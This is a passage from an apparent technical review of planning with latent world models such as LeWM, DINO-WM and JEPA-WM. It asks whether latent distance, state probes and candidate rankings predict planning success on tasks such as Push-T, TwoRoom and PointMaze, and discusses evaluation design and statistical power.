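In the two-number example, n has nothing to do with position. The other 190 directions in TwoRoom probably do encode position, but in a curved form, because little changes between images except the agent's position. With the full input, TRM's Spearman correlations for three versions of LeWM were between 0.54 and 0.62. When the researchers removed the difference along the two position directions, the correlations were still between 0.51 and 0.59. The remaining directions therefore contain useful information about position, although straight-line distance along them is a useless planning score.

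*Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (You, Tao and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the latents lie near a curved surface. A straight line between two latents can leave this surface and pass through points that correspond to no real scene. The paper's method links training latents that are among each other's nearest neighbours and uses the length of the shortest path along these links as the planning score. For the most distant goals tested, this score raised LeWM's success rate from 27% to 95% on TwoRoom and from 81% to 100% on Reacher.

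The number of dimensions also makes latent distance less informative for distant goals. If LeWM's latents were standard Gaussian, the squared distance between unrelated images would average 384, with a standard deviation of only 39. Two scenes that both look unlike the goal would then get similar scores, even if one was physically much closer. *LiND-JEPA* (2026) reports this pattern for real images encoded by LeWM and DINO-WM, with latent distance flattening out as physical distance to the goal increases.

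SIGReg also affects how much each part of the state counts, as *Anisotropic Representations Improve Planning in JEPA World Models* (2026) shows for a simplified encoder. Suppose the encoder is an invertible linear map A of the true state, whose covariance in the training data is Σ. If the latents vary equally in all directions, then AΣAᵀ = cI for some constant c. Rearranging gives AᵀA = cΣ⁻¹, so the squared latent distance for a state error Δx is

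‖AΔx‖² = c·Δxᵀ Σ⁻¹ Δx

An error in a variable therefore counts more if that variable varied little in the training recordings. If the standard deviation was 100 pixels for the pusher's position and 20 pixels for the block's, a 10-pixel error in the block's position would count 25 times as much as the same error in the pusher's. This weighting might suit a pushing task, but it depends on the recordings, not the task.

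In an ideal case, latent distance matches physical distance. *The SIGReg Objective as Variational Free Energy* (2026) discusses a theorem about worlds whose state variables are independent and Gaussian. In such a world, an encoder that fully satisfies both training objectives recovers the state up to a rotation, which leaves all distances unchanged. The paper adds that the match requires broad coverage of the possible states, and that when the latent has many more dimensions than the world, a Gaussian distribution of latents doesn't determine which directions carry the state. LeWM's latents for TwoRoom have 192 dimensions for a two-dimensional position.

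*Latent Projection for Latent Planning* (2026) looks for the useful directions without position labels. It fits a linear model of how latents change over time and measures distance only along the directions in which the next latent can be predicted with the most certainty. The paper reports large gains on two-dimensional navigation tasks. It notes that a better choice of directions can't restore information the encoder lost or correct errors in the rollout.

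### Correlations between latent and state distance

A simple way to look for this mismatch is to take many pairs of frames and compare the distance between their latents with the distance between their true states. Two papers did this for LeWM, and one also tested DINO-WM. The table gives Spearman correlations:

| Task | LeWM, Hu and colleagues | LeWM, *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* | DINO-WM, Hu and colleagues |
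|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.70 |
| Reacher | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| OGBench-Cube | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.46 |
| TwoRoom | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.85 |
| PointMaze | 0.52 | not tested | 0.50 |

The two sets of LeWM results agree closely on every shared task except Reacher. According to Hu and colleagues, probes recover most of the task state accurately from both models, so the low correlations don't mean the information is missing.

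A low correlation doesn't mean planning will fail either. In the second paper, LeWM solved 84.8% of Reacher episodes and 66.4% of Cube episodes despite correlations near zero. Those correlations came from random pairs of frames, which are often far apart in time or from different episodes, whereas a planner compares outcomes from one start with one goal. When LeWM ranked random candidate action sequences in Reacher, its average Spearman correlation was 0.504, far higher than either figure in the table. Comparing several outcomes with the same goal would be a more relevant test than comparing random pairs.

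The second paper also studied a task with two balls, one controlled by the agent and one that bounces on its own. LeWM's latent distance had a correlation of about 0.4 with differences in the bouncing ball's position but about zero for the controlled ball, and planning succeeded in 1.1% of trials. The correlation can't establish the paper's conclusion that the encoder fails to capture the controlled ball, because a position can be decodable and still have no effect on distance. A probe could show whether the ball's position is decodable. In a version of the model trained with an extra network that had to recover features of both balls' positions, the correlation for the controlled ball was 0.43 and planning succeeded in 92.4% of trials.

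### Similar probes but different planning on Push-T

The clearest comparison between decoding and ranking on Push-T comes from *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models*. The paper calls a planning score decision-metric aligned if it puts every pair of candidates in the same order as their true costs. It compares four versions of LeWM, each trained for one pass through the data:

| Version | State probe R² | Spearman, random candidates | Planning success |
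|---|---|---|---|
| LeWM | 0.90 | 0.280 | 49.3% |
| With action recovery | 0.89 | 0.420 | 64.0% |
| With action recovery, goal actions, reward and value | 0.89 | 0.410 | 71.3% |
| DA-LeWM | 0.90 | 0.412 | 92.7% |

During training, DA-LeWM uses one small network, h₁, for action recovery and another, h₂, for the demonstrated action. A later frame from the same recording serves as the goal:

L = L_LeWM + 0.1·‖h₁(z_t, z_{t+1}) − a_t‖² + 0.1·‖h₂(z_t, z_g) − a_t‖²

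Both networks are used only in training, so the planner still uses ordinary latent distance. The extra targets can help only by changing the encoder and predictor. One measured change is that larger actions now tend to produce larger changes in the latent. The correlation between action size and the size of the latent change rose from −0.03 in LeWM to 0.38 with action recovery and 0.43 in DA-LeWM.

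The probe scores don't reflect the differences in success. The ranking results explain only part of them, because the last three versions have nearly the same correlation but differ by up to 29 percentage points in success. These correlations are for random candidates, and the advantage over LeWM disappears by the end of the search. The state probe's R² may also miss a relevant change in one quantity, such as the block's angle, because it summarises seven.

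The size of the improvement also depends on the training setup. With a weight of 0.03 instead of 0.1 on the goal-action target, success was 63.3%. After ten passes through the data, DA-LeWM reached 98.7%, compared with 96% in LeWM's published results. Much of DA-LeWM's advantage therefore comes from learning faster. Each version had only one main training run, so small differences between them are weak evidence.

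### When latent distance guarantees the right order

The same paper's condition for a correct ranking follows from its bound on D, the latent distance to the goal, for a candidate with true cost J. The planner uses D squared, which gives the same order. With k₁ and k₂ as the limits on how much the encoder stretches true distances and ε as the largest prediction error, the bound is

k₁J − ε ≤ D ≤ k₂J + ε

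To prove this, let e be the latent of the real final image. The predicted latent is within ε of e, so by the triangle inequality D differs from ‖e − z_g‖ by at most ε. By the assumption about the encoder, ‖e − z_g‖ lies between k₁J and k₂J, and the bound follows.

If candidates A and B meet the condition k₁J_B > k₂J_A + 2ε, applying the upper bound to A and the lower bound to B gives

D_A ≤ k₂J_A + ε < k₁J_B − ε ≤ D_B

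so the planner ranks A first.

The assumption about the encoder rules out the problem in the two-number example. If the true cost depends only on x, a candidate can reach x = 0 with the wrong n. Its true cost is then zero but its latent distance is not, so no finite k₂ satisfies the bound. The lower factor, k₁, can also fail, because the paper's true cost for Push-T includes the pusher's velocity, which a single image doesn't show. If a candidate ends with everything in the right place but the pusher moving at the wrong speed, its image is identical to the goal image. k₁ must then be zero, so the condition for a correct ranking can never hold.

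The paper doesn't estimate k₁, k₂ or ε, and a low average prediction loss doesn't limit the worst error. The paper instead tests a softer condition on 64 random candidates per case. It fits a line D ≈ κJ and calls a pair of candidates safe if κ times their difference in true cost exceeds the sum of their deviations from the line. If a share p of the pairs is safe, Kendall's tau must be at least 2p − 1. For LeWM, p averaged 0.29, which guarantees only that tau is at least −0.42. The measured tau was 0.24. Many pairs are therefore in the right order without meeting even the softer condition.

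Hu and colleagues derive a different bound, which separates the effect of latent distance from that of prediction errors. For M candidates, the top-scored one has a squared state distance from the goal that exceeds the best candidate's by at most

2s_q√(M(1 − ρ)) + (2s_q/s_z)(2C_z·C_roll + C_roll²)

ρ is the Pearson correlation between the squared latent and state distances of the real outcomes, and s_z and s_q are the standard deviations of those distances. C_z is the largest latent distance from a real outcome to the goal, and C_roll is the largest prediction error. The first term is zero if ρ = 1, and the second is zero if the predictions are exact. But the bound is very loose. With 300 candidates and ρ = 0.9, the first term alone is 11 times s_q.

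### Separating the distance from the predictor

The rankings that Zhang and Li based on real final images also separate the two causes, because they show how well the planner would do with the same distance but a perfect predictor. The table compares the normalised regret for predicted and real outcomes in the last round of a small CEM search:

| Task | JEPA-WM, predicted | JEPA-WM, real outcome | DINO-WM, predicted | DINO-WM, real outcome |
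|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointMaze | 0.61 | 0.06 | 0.59 | 0.08 |
| Push-T | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| Wall | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Meta-World | 0.94 | 0.83 | not tested | not tested |

Replacing JEPA-WM's predictions with real outcomes removes about 90% of its regret on PointMaze, so the predictor is the main problem there. On Push-T, it removes only 9%, and most of the regret comes from the distance. With the other three Push-T candidate sets, the replacement does not reduce regret. With recorded actions, for example, regret is 0.27 for predicted latents and 0.33 for real outcomes.

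If latent distance gives little weight to the block, better predictions of the block can't change the ranking much, so a small improvement doesn't prove that the predictor is accurate. The opposite experiment keeps the predictor and replaces the distance. The TwoRoom study did this by scoring decoded positions. For LeWM on Push-T, it replaced latent distance with its network trained on true state distances. For 96 candidates and a goal 50 steps ahead, the Spearman correlation rose from 0.490 to 0.957 with the same predicted latents. LeWM's predictions therefore contained enough information to rank these candidates almost perfectly. This supports the conclusion that distance is the larger problem on Push-T, although the two experiments used different models and candidates.

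For the scripted Push-T candidates, however, Zhang and Li found that using the real final image instead of the model's prediction raised Hit@1 from 2.4% to 20.7%, where chance is 5.8%. Normalised regret fell from 1.07 to 0.60, so prediction errors caused much of the poor ranking. But Hit@1 was still 18.3% when they scored the candidates against another case's goal image, because every case had the same target pose for the block. The gain therefore does not show that latent distance can distinguish between goals.

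Neither cause explains rankings that fail because the latent doesn't encode the position at all. This happened in Masip and colleagues' LIBERO-Goal tests, where success largely followed how well the latents encoded the objects. Identifying such failures still requires a probe.

### Training latent distances to follow physical ones

Researchers can also change the latent space itself. Hu and colleagues add a loss to LeWM that rewards a high correlation between squared latent distances and squared state distances:

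L_corr = 1 − corr(‖z_i − z_j‖², ‖q_i − q_j‖²)

Here q contains the task-relevant state variables, taken from the simulator during training. Half of the pairs come from the same short clip and half from different episodes, so the loss covers both small and large differences. The method, SCALE, improved LeWM's average success on five tasks by 2.5 to 10.2 percentage points with a variant of CEM.

They also used the same state labels to train a network that outputs the state from the latent. The state became highly decodable, but planning improved less consistently than with SCALE. Because both methods received the same information, the comparison is good evidence that planning depends on how the latents are arranged as well as on what they contain. Training for decodability can still improve the distances, as it did in the two-ball task, but the objective doesn't require it to.

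Other methods need no state labels. *Temporal Straightening for Latent Planning* (2026) penalises sharp bends in the path that latents follow over time, which makes straight-line distance a better measure of progress towards the goal. *CARE-WM* (Lin and Zhao, 2026) trains LeWM's predictor on its own predictions and adjusts the regularisation strength during training. It reports lower rollout errors and closer agreement between latent rankings and physical costs.

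Improving the distances can make positions harder to decode. *The Content-Geometry Tradeoff in World Models* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaces SIGReg with a looser rule, SVReg, which requires only a minimum spread along random directions. The encoder can then shrink whatever is hard to predict, which removes noise and smooths paths through the latent space. But the position of an object that rests most of the time and moves only on contact is also hard to predict, so the encoder may drop it when the latent has limited capacity.

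The planning results fit this explanation. For difficult goals in a medium-sized maze, SVReg succeeded 81.3% of the time and a version with SIGReg succeeded 78.2% of the time. On OGBench-Cube, where the agent has to move an object, the SIGReg version reached 87.4% and SVReg less than 77%. To preserve information about such objects, Ren and colleagues train a small part of the latent to change slowly and use a predictor that copies the current latent unless it has learned to change it. This version had the highest success rate of the methods they compared on the difficult maze goals, Reacher, Cube and Push-T.

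## Do the two measures predict planning success?

The two measures predict planning success only roughly. Large differences in action ranking often go with large differences in planning success, but small ones are unreliable predictors. Models with nearly identical probe scores can succeed at very different rates. The success rate is also an imprecise measure, because it varies with the planner, the choice of goals and chance.

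Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) described a similar problem in older world models in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. They called it objective mismatch because the models are trained to predict the next step accurately, whereas the planner needs to earn a high reward. They trained 1,000 models of cartpole, in which a moving cart balances a pole, and 2,400 of half-cheetah, a simulated running robot. Planning with models that predicted expert recordings better tended to earn more reward, but the trend did not hold when the test data covered the whole range of possible states. They also altered the last layer of one cartpole model, about 1% of its parameters, to make planning with it worse. The reward fell from 176 to 98, while the model's predictions on held-out data became slightly more accurate.

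Models that predict images have the same problem. *A Control-Centric Benchmark for Video Prediction* (2023) compared six models in each environment. Models with better image-quality scores didn't always lead to better planning, and how closely the two were related depended on the task. *Beyond Visual Quality* (2026) points out that a predicted future can score well as a video without helping a planner choose between actions.

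### Planning with and without replanning

Zhang and Li measured ranking and closed-loop success in the same episodes. They ran JEPA-WM and DINO-WM with a small search (five rounds of 64 candidates) and with the large search from the released evaluation (30 rounds of 300). The agent either executed a single 30-step plan or replanned every five steps. After each single-plan search, they also executed every candidate from the last round. These are JEPA-WM's results, as percentages of 144 episodes:

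| Task and search | Success, replanning | Success, single plan | Some final candidate succeeds | Top-scored candidate succeeds | Random final candidate succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointMaze, small | 89.6 | 61.8 | 90.3 | 56.2 | 34.0 |
| PointMaze, large | 91.0 | 77.1 | 91.7 | 75.7 | 76.9 |
| Push-T, small | 36.1 | 12.5 | 26.4 | 18.1 | 1.8 |
| Push-T, large | 68.1 | 67.4 | 68.8 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
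| Wall, small | 54.9 | 27.1 | 36.1 | 29.9 | 3.9 |
| Wall, large | 87.5 | 73.6 | 84.0 | 74.3 | 71.7 |

A single plan can fail in three ways. In a coverage failure, none of the final candidates reaches the goal. In a selection failure, at least one candidate reaches the goal, but the model ranks an unsuccessful one first. In an execution failure, the top-ranked candidate would have reached the goal, but CEM executes the average of the elites, which misses it.

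The small search usually finds a successful candidate on PointMaze, so the main problem there is selecting it. On Push-T and Wall the main problem is coverage, since 74% of searches on Push-T and 64% on Wall end without a successful candidate. Executing the average instead of the top-scored candidate raised success by about 6 points on PointMaze and lowered it by about 6 on Push-T.

With the large search, the top-scored candidate does about as well as a random one from the last round. Similarity among the final candidates doesn't fully explain this. In the 82 of 144 PointMaze episodes where some final candidates succeeded and others failed, the top-scored candidate succeeded 72.0% of the time and a random one 74.1%.

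Ranking still matters in a large search. The planning score selected the elites in all 30 rounds, and on Push-T a random candidate from the last round succeeded 66.7% of the time, compared with 1.8% after the small search. Poor ranking in an early round can also cause a coverage failure by leading the search away from good candidates. Testing the ranking only on the last round's candidates would miss both effects.

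### Why PointMaze succeeds either way

With replanning, JEPA-WM reaches the goal in about 90% of PointMaze episodes with either the small or the large search. Yet it misses more than a third of the available successes with the small search, and its final choice with the large search is no better than a random pick. Replanning compensates for these poor choices because a plan that would miss the goal after 30 steps may still start in the right direction, and later searches can correct it.

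Replanning improves success on PointMaze even when it uses less computation. Six small searches score 1,920 candidates in total and lead to 89.6% success, whereas one large search scores 9,000 and leads to 77.1%. On Push-T, however, a larger search helps more than new observations. When Zhang and Li scored 1,920 candidates to make a single plan, 48.6% of episodes succeeded, compared with 36.1% for six small searches with replanning. This may be because a bad push is harder to undo than a wrong turn, though they didn't test this.

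Comparing ranking and success across tasks can therefore mislead. In the last round of the small search, JEPA-WM's normalised regret is worse on PointMaze (0.61) than on Wall (0.38), but it succeeds much more often on PointMaze with replanning. Comparing the two models within a task avoids this problem. Their regrets differ by more than 0.02 only on Wall, where JEPA-WM has 0.38 and DINO-WM 0.50. JEPA-WM also succeeds more often there, by 23 points with the small search and 15 with the large one. We would expect this if better ranking helps, but the comparison covers only one pair of models.

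### Better scorers without more success

Zhang and Li's reachability score ranked fixed candidates better but did not improve planning on PointMaze, even though selection limits single plans there and a better scorer should help. Success fell from 33 of 48 episodes to 28 when the score chose among the planner's candidates, and to 21 when it guided the search. The drop to 28 could be chance, since an exact paired test would give p = 0.06 even if every changed outcome had gone from success to failure. The scorer had learned something useful, because a version trained on shuffled labels succeeded in only five episodes.

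For Push-T, they trained a scorer to predict how much of the target area the block would cover. On new candidates, choosing with the scorer improved overlap about half as much as a perfect choice would have. Planning still succeeded in 0 of 48 episodes both with and without it. This is weak evidence against better ranking, because the candidates were poor. In the 48 training cases, none of the 64 candidates reached the 95% overlap that counted as success, so even a perfect scorer would have failed.

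### Decoded error across a series of checkpoints

Cheung and He tested whether a decoding measure tracks success as a model trains. They continued training the released LeWM on Push-T for five more passes through the data, in three separate runs, and saved a checkpoint after each pass. For every checkpoint, they decoded the predicted next latent with their frozen decoder and measured planning success. The last column covers episodes in which the block starts where the training data are sparse:

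| Extra passes | Decoded one-step error | Success, all episodes | Success, sparse regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00334 | 90.0% | 80.0% |
| 1 | 0.00227 | 94.4% | 89.2% |
| 2 | 0.00211 | 93.6% | 85.8% |
| 3 | 0.00207 | 94.2% | 86.7% |
| 4 | 0.00203 | 94.7% | 88.3% |
| 5 | 0.00201 | 94.7% | 87.5% |

After the first pass, the error kept falling but planning success stayed flat. Across the 15 checkpoints from passes one to five, the correlation between error and success was −0.010. Including the starting model changes the correlation to −0.88, but that is due entirely to the change during the first pass.

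Planning success may not have risen after the first pass because it was already near 95%, with little room for improvement. Cheung and He tested this explanation by dividing the workspace into an 8 × 8 grid and counting how often the block lay in each cell in the training data. In regions where the block rarely appeared, success started at 80.0%, so there was room to improve, but it still didn't rise after the first pass.

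A correlation of −0.010 is weak evidence that decoded error doesn't matter. Even 15 independent models would give a 95% confidence interval of about −0.5 to 0.5, and these checkpoints come from only three runs. The first pass reduced the error by 32% and raised success by 4.4 points. The later passes brought the total reduction to only 39.7%. At the same rate, that further reduction would add about one point of success. Cheung and He estimate that a single evaluation on their 50 test trajectories can't resolve differences smaller than 4 to 7 points.

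The results could therefore reflect either no further benefit or a small one. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reviews earlier findings that further gains in model accuracy improved performance less and less, and a small benefit would fit that pattern. Either way, selecting the checkpoint with the lowest error would have had no measurable advantage over stopping after one pass.

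On TwoRoom, the same procedure reduced the decoded error by 93%, but success changed by −0.7 points, with an interval from −4.2 to +3.1. The starting model succeeded 82% to 88% of the time, so there was room for improvement there too. Cheung and He also tried an extra loss that trained the encoder to output the true state. It reduced the error by 92%, no more than ordinary training did in the same number of passes.

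The success rate varied widely between evaluations. When Cheung and He tested the unchanged starting models with different random seeds, success ranged from 84% to 96% on Push-T and from 58% to 84% on OGBench-Cube. A comparison based on one evaluation of each model could therefore show a large difference even if the models perform equally well.

### How the evaluation protocol changed LeWM's result

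The choice of goals can affect success more than the choice of model. Singh ran the released LeWM on TwoRoom with three kinds of goal:

| Goal | Step limit | Success |
|---|---|---|
| The frame 25 steps after the start | 50 | 84% |
| The frame 100 steps after the start | 150 | 14% |
| The recorded target of the episode | 150 | 8% |

The 84% and 8% results come from the same 50 starting episodes. All three rows use the same encoder, so they have the same probe score, which can't explain the differences between them.

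The LeWM paper describes goals 100 steps away, but the released code uses 25, and only the 25-step setting reproduces the paper's success rate of about 87%. The 100-step goals are also unusual, because only 6,056 recordings are long enough to supply one, and the program that collected the data had reached its own target in only 91 of those.

Singh also compared the released model with two reproductions. Prediction error is relative to a forecast in which nothing moves, so lower is better:

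| Model | One-step error | Success, 25 steps away | Success, 100 steps away, limit 50 | Success, 100 steps away, limit 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early reproduction | 0.829 | 78% | 54% | 80% |
| Released LeWM | 0.410 | 84% | 12% | 14% |
| Corrected reproduction | 0.116 | 94% | 20% | 26% |

Success rises as the error falls for nearby goals, but for distant goals the least accurate model does best by a wide margin. With the 50-step limit, the other two models overshoot and end farther from the goal on average than an agent acting at random.

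Accuracy may not be the cause, because the early reproduction receives one frame at a time while the other two receive three. Singh also trained each reproduction only once. Even the order for nearby goals is uncertain, because the gap between 94% and 84% is five episodes (p = 0.06).

A mismatch between training and test images can also make planning fail without affecting the probe score. Singh first evaluated three models in a simplified 32-pixel copy of TwoRoom, where planning did worse than choosing actions at random. The position probe still had an R² of 0.99, because Singh tested it on the original images.

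### Which errors matter for choosing actions

Min and colleagues tried to find which step of planning misranks candidate action sequences. For 64 start states per task, they executed 300 action sequences proposed by LeWM's planner. They ranked the sequences by the latent distance from the goal to either the predicted outcome or the real one. Using real outcomes instead of predicted ones raised the Spearman correlation between latent distance and physical error from 0.193 to 0.631 on Push-T and from 0.464 to 0.975 on Reacher. Prediction errors therefore caused much of the poor ranking on these candidates.

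On Cube, the correlation stayed near zero even with real outcomes for all five kinds of model tested, so latent distance itself fails to rank these candidates. Yet LeWM solved 58% to 84% of Cube episodes in Cheung and He's tests. Some of those episodes may have been easy, since random actions solved 48% in another study's setup, but a near-zero correlation doesn't rule out planning success.

Min and colleagues also divided the prediction error into two parts. For K candidates from the same start, let e_j be the predicted final latent of candidate j minus the real one, and let ē be the average of these errors:

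(1/K) Σ‖e_j‖² = ‖ē‖² + (1/K) Σ‖e_j − ē‖²

The term ‖ē‖² measures the error that all candidates share, and the remaining term measures errors in the predicted differences between them. A shared error can still change the ranking, because shifting every predicted latent in the same direction moves some closer to the goal and others farther away.

They tested four more kinds of model on four tasks with new start states. The shared error was the larger part of the prediction error in 14 of the 16 combinations. In six of those 14, correcting only the differences between candidates improved the ranking and the elites more than correcting only the shared error, although it left more prediction error. Reducing the largest part of the loss may therefore not be the best way to improve a planner's choices. But when they executed LeWM's selected actions in a separate test, correcting the shared error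 helped more on Push-T and Reacher.

These corrections use the real outcomes, which a planner doesn't have. Min and colleagues therefore looked for a training objective with a similar effect, in 72 runs covering six objectives, four tasks and three seeds. Some objectives improved the predicted effects of actions, but neither of the two they tested in planning was confirmed to be better than the same amount of ordinary training. On Reacher, one reduced the error in the predicted effects by 8.4%, but success fell by 2.3 points, with an interval from −8.1 to +3.5, so a modest improvement is still possible.

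### Equal decodability, unequal success

*Learning Intrinsic Dynamics in Latent World Models* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained LeWM on Push-T recordings with 24 visual appearances. It added a training target in which a network recovered the action either from two consecutive latents or from the difference between them.

After training, new probes decoded actions from latent differences about equally well for both methods, with R² values of 0.846 and 0.850. Planning success averaged 77.2% for the method that used both latents and 65.8% for the method that used their difference. This gap is weak evidence because each average comes from three training runs, and the difference method's success had a standard deviation of 14.7 points across runs. The difference method's three runs are stronger evidence, because their success varied this much while their R² had a standard deviation of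 only 0.002.

This probe decoded actions, but *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* found the same pattern among LeWM variants with a probe that decoded the Push-T state.

### A high rank correlation with fewer successes

A rank correlation can be high overall even when the ranking of the best candidates changes. In *SOAR*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) speed up JEPA-WM by computing fewer of its 256 patch vectors after the first rollout step. They check whether the faster rollout ranks candidates in the same order as the full one. Their correlation therefore measures agreement between two versions of a model, not with true costs.

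With half of the patches, the median Spearman correlation on Push-T was 0.85, but successful episodes fell from 60 to 43 out of 96.

CEM uses only the order of the scores, so any change that preserves this order leaves the plan the same. But this planner keeps only the top ten of 300 candidates, called elites, so the order near the top matters most. If both sets of scores are normally distributed and have a rank correlation of 0.85, they share only about five of their ten elites on average. The planner then samples new candidates around the altered set and repeats this for up to 30 rounds. Li and colleagues measured the correlation on 16 candidates from the first round, which vary more than later ones, so agreement may be lower later in the search.

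Rank agreement was still a useful guide. Li and colleagues also let the planner choose the number of patches at each decision, using fewer only if the correlation with the full ranking was at least 0.9. With this method, the planner succeeded 56 times on Push-T, and planning was 2.3 times faster on average across seven tasks. Agreement also partly predicted which tasks would have fewer successes when the planner used half of the patches at every decision. The four robot-arm tasks had the highest agreement, and none lost more than four successes, while PointMaze lost 11. Wall was an exception because it lost only four successes, although its agreement was similar to that of PointMaze and Push-T.

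### Evidence that better scores can improve planning

Shi and colleagues ranked candidate action sequences by predicted latent distance and by real latent distance, then compared the two rankings. Training the network to recover actions from both latents raised the Spearman correlation from between 0.15 and 0.17 to about 0.40, and planning success from 9.1% to 77.2%. This training also changed the encoder, so the better ranking may not account for the whole gain in success.

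Experiments that change only the planning score give stronger evidence. On the difficult TwoRoom cases, LeWM's success rate rose from almost zero to over 90% when the planner scored decoded positions instead of latent distance. But better ranking may have little effect when the planner already finds successful candidates in most episodes.

Some evidence also supports decoding measures. The first pass of Cheung and He's extra training reduced decoded error and increased success. Before that training, their Push-T model had larger errors in the block's position in sparsely recorded regions than in well-covered ones, and its success was 18 points lower there. The interval for the difference in success is wide, from 2 to 39 points, and the sparse regions lie near the edges of the workspace, where the task may be harder for other reasons.

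### How many models a trustworthy correlation needs

A study needs about 29 independent models to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5 at the usual 5% significance level. If the true correlation is 0.7, it needs about 14.

Too few test episodes increase these numbers. If a model's true success rate is 80%, the measured rate has a standard error of 5.7 points with 50 episodes and 1.8 points with 500. Suppose the models' true success rates have a standard deviation of 5 points. The expected correlation is then

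measured correlation = true correlation × √(5² / (5² + standard error²))

If the true correlation is 0.7, the measured correlation would be 0.46 with 50 episodes per model and 0.66 with 500. Detecting the correlation would take about 35 models with 50 episodes each, or 16 with 500.

Checkpoints from one training run aren't independent, and neither are repeated runs of one method. Ten methods with three runs each would therefore provide less information than 30 unrelated models. Repeated runs are still necessary because planning success can vary greatly between them, as it did in Shi and colleagues' experiment.

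Testing one model on more episodes doesn't solve this problem. In a test Singh planned in advance, one model reached goals in the same room 39 points more often than equally distant goals across the wall (p = 3 × 10⁻⁸). When Singh corrected the scale of the actions, the gap fell to 13 points. With another trained model, the gap was −6 points, which wasn't distinguishable from zero.

Researchers should also calculate the correlation separately for each task, using the same planner, goals and step limit for every model. Pooling tasks could hide a relationship or create a false one, as the comparison of PointMaze and Wall illustrates. A reasonable minimum would be four tasks, two that involve navigation and two that involve moving objects, with about 30 models per task and 500 episodes per model.

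None of these studies of latent world models comes close to that. Min and colleagues did 72 runs, 18 per task, all starting from the same trained model, and measured planning success for only nine of the 18. Training costs needn't be an obstacle for small models. Singh paid about $6 per training run on TwoRoom, so 120 runs would cost about $720.

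## What can be measured without simulator ground truth?

Most of the tests so far need a simulator, either to supply the true positions of objects or to return to the same state and execute another candidate action sequence. Recordings of real robots don't allow either. BridgeData V2, a set of WidowX robot arm recordings, gives the gripper's position and orientation in every frame but no object positions. A probe trained on these recordings can test whether the latents encode the gripper's position and orientation, but not whether they encode the positions of the objects it moves. Researchers also can't reset a real scene exactly for every candidate.

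Researchers still have the images and the recorded actions, and several tests use only these.

### Ranking recorded actions on a real robot

The simplest substitute is to treat the recorded action sequence as the expert sequence. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* did this on BridgeData V2, with a later frame of the same recording as the goal and 100 random alternatives that had the same spread as the recorded actions. The dataset has no success labels, but this matters little because the recorded actions led to the later frame whether or not the robot completed its task.

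The predictors trained for this test ranked the recorded actions reliably only for goals a few steps ahead. The longest reliable range was between zero and five steps, depending on the encoder, which is no further than in simulation. A distance counted as reliable if the average expert percentile was at most 10, and a range of zero means that no tested distance met this threshold. The recordings have five frames per second, so the best range is only one second. The dataset has 2,958 usable episodes, but each curve averages three runs of 20 episodes, so the result for each encoder uses at most 60 of them.

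The paper also tested V-JEPA 2-AC, a released version of V-JEPA 2 with a predictor that takes actions as input, on 100 episodes without retraining. Its ranking of the recorded actions was better than chance for goals one step ahead but close to chance for goals ten steps ahead. The rollouts covered only five steps, so the ten-step result may reflect the distance to the goal as much as the model. V-JEPA 2-AC had also been trained on different robot data.

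This test can't measure regret, because nobody knows where the alternative action sequences would have ended. If an alternative gets a better planning score than the recorded sequence, the model may be wrong, or the alternative may be another way to reach the goal.

The same paper tested in simulation whether the range predicts planning success. For eight additional Meta-World tasks, the paper predicted at least 95% success where the range was positive and at most 30% where it was zero, and seven of the eight predictions were right. But four of these tasks were close variants of training tasks, while the other four involved new objects or movements. The planner succeeded in 98.8% of episodes on the variants and 10.0% on the other four. Predicting success for the variants and failure for the rest would probably have done as well.

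### Choosing the true sequence in navigation recordings

In navigation, researchers can estimate where an untried action sequence would have taken the robot. Each action is a movement of the robot itself, so adding up the movements gives its final position if nothing blocks the way. The same calculation can't show where a pushed object would go.

Wang, Gao and Shen (2026), in *Predicting Consequences and Reinforcing Navigation Policies with Latent World Models*, used this in a test on outdoor recordings. They gave each model the current image, a goal image from later in the recording, and either three or five action sequences. The model had to pick the sequence that the robot had executed; the others came from elsewhere in the dataset.

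They tested three datasets. RECON contains outdoor recordings with many lawns and houses, SCAND was filmed on a campus with people moving about, and the third is their own set of about six hours from a campus, residential areas and parks. Their model, LWM, is unrelated to LeWM. It predicts latents and then uses a second network, instead of latent distance, to score how well they match the goal. NWM generates an image of each outcome and compares it with the goal image. These are the percentages of correct choices among five sequences, where chance is 20%:

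| Model | RECON | SCAND | Own recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| NWM | 27.2 | 26.0 | 26.3 |
| DINO-WM | 73.9 | 24.4 | 40.4 |
| LWM, small version | 79.2 | 47.7 | 51.6 |
| LWM, large version that sees the goal first | 88.1 | 71.0 | 83.8 |

DINO-WM does well on RECON but is barely above chance on SCAND, so a good result on one set of recordings may not carry over to another.

In a second test, Wang and colleagues had each model choose among 64 typical action sequences and measured how far the chosen one would end from the goal. On RECON, DINO-WM's average error was 5.94 and the small LWM's was 1.90, although the two were almost equal at picking the true sequence out of three (84.1% and 85.3%). Like regret, the distance reflects how bad a wrong choice is, which the percentages leave out.

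The comparison favours LWM because its training resembles the test. For each image, the training program takes action sequences from other recordings, calculates how far from the goal they would end, and trains the model to give better scores to those that end closer. In an experiment on SCAND, accuracy in choosing among five sequences was 23.8% with one training sequence per image and 58.5% with 16. The version in the last row of the table has a further advantage because it alone receives the goal image before predicting. It could estimate the movement between the two images and look for the matching sequence without predicting any outcome.

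### Recovering actions and recognising success

Another substitute is to decode quantities that the recordings contain. Nilaksh, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstruction or Semantics?*, compared six image encoders this way. Three (VAE, VA-VAE and Cosmos) had learned to compress images so that a decoder could reconstruct the pixels. The other three (V-JEPA 2.1, Web-DINO and SigLIP 2) had learned more abstract features, which the paper calls semantic. The researchers froze each encoder and trained the same kind of diffusion model on BridgeData V2 to predict future latents from past latents and actions.

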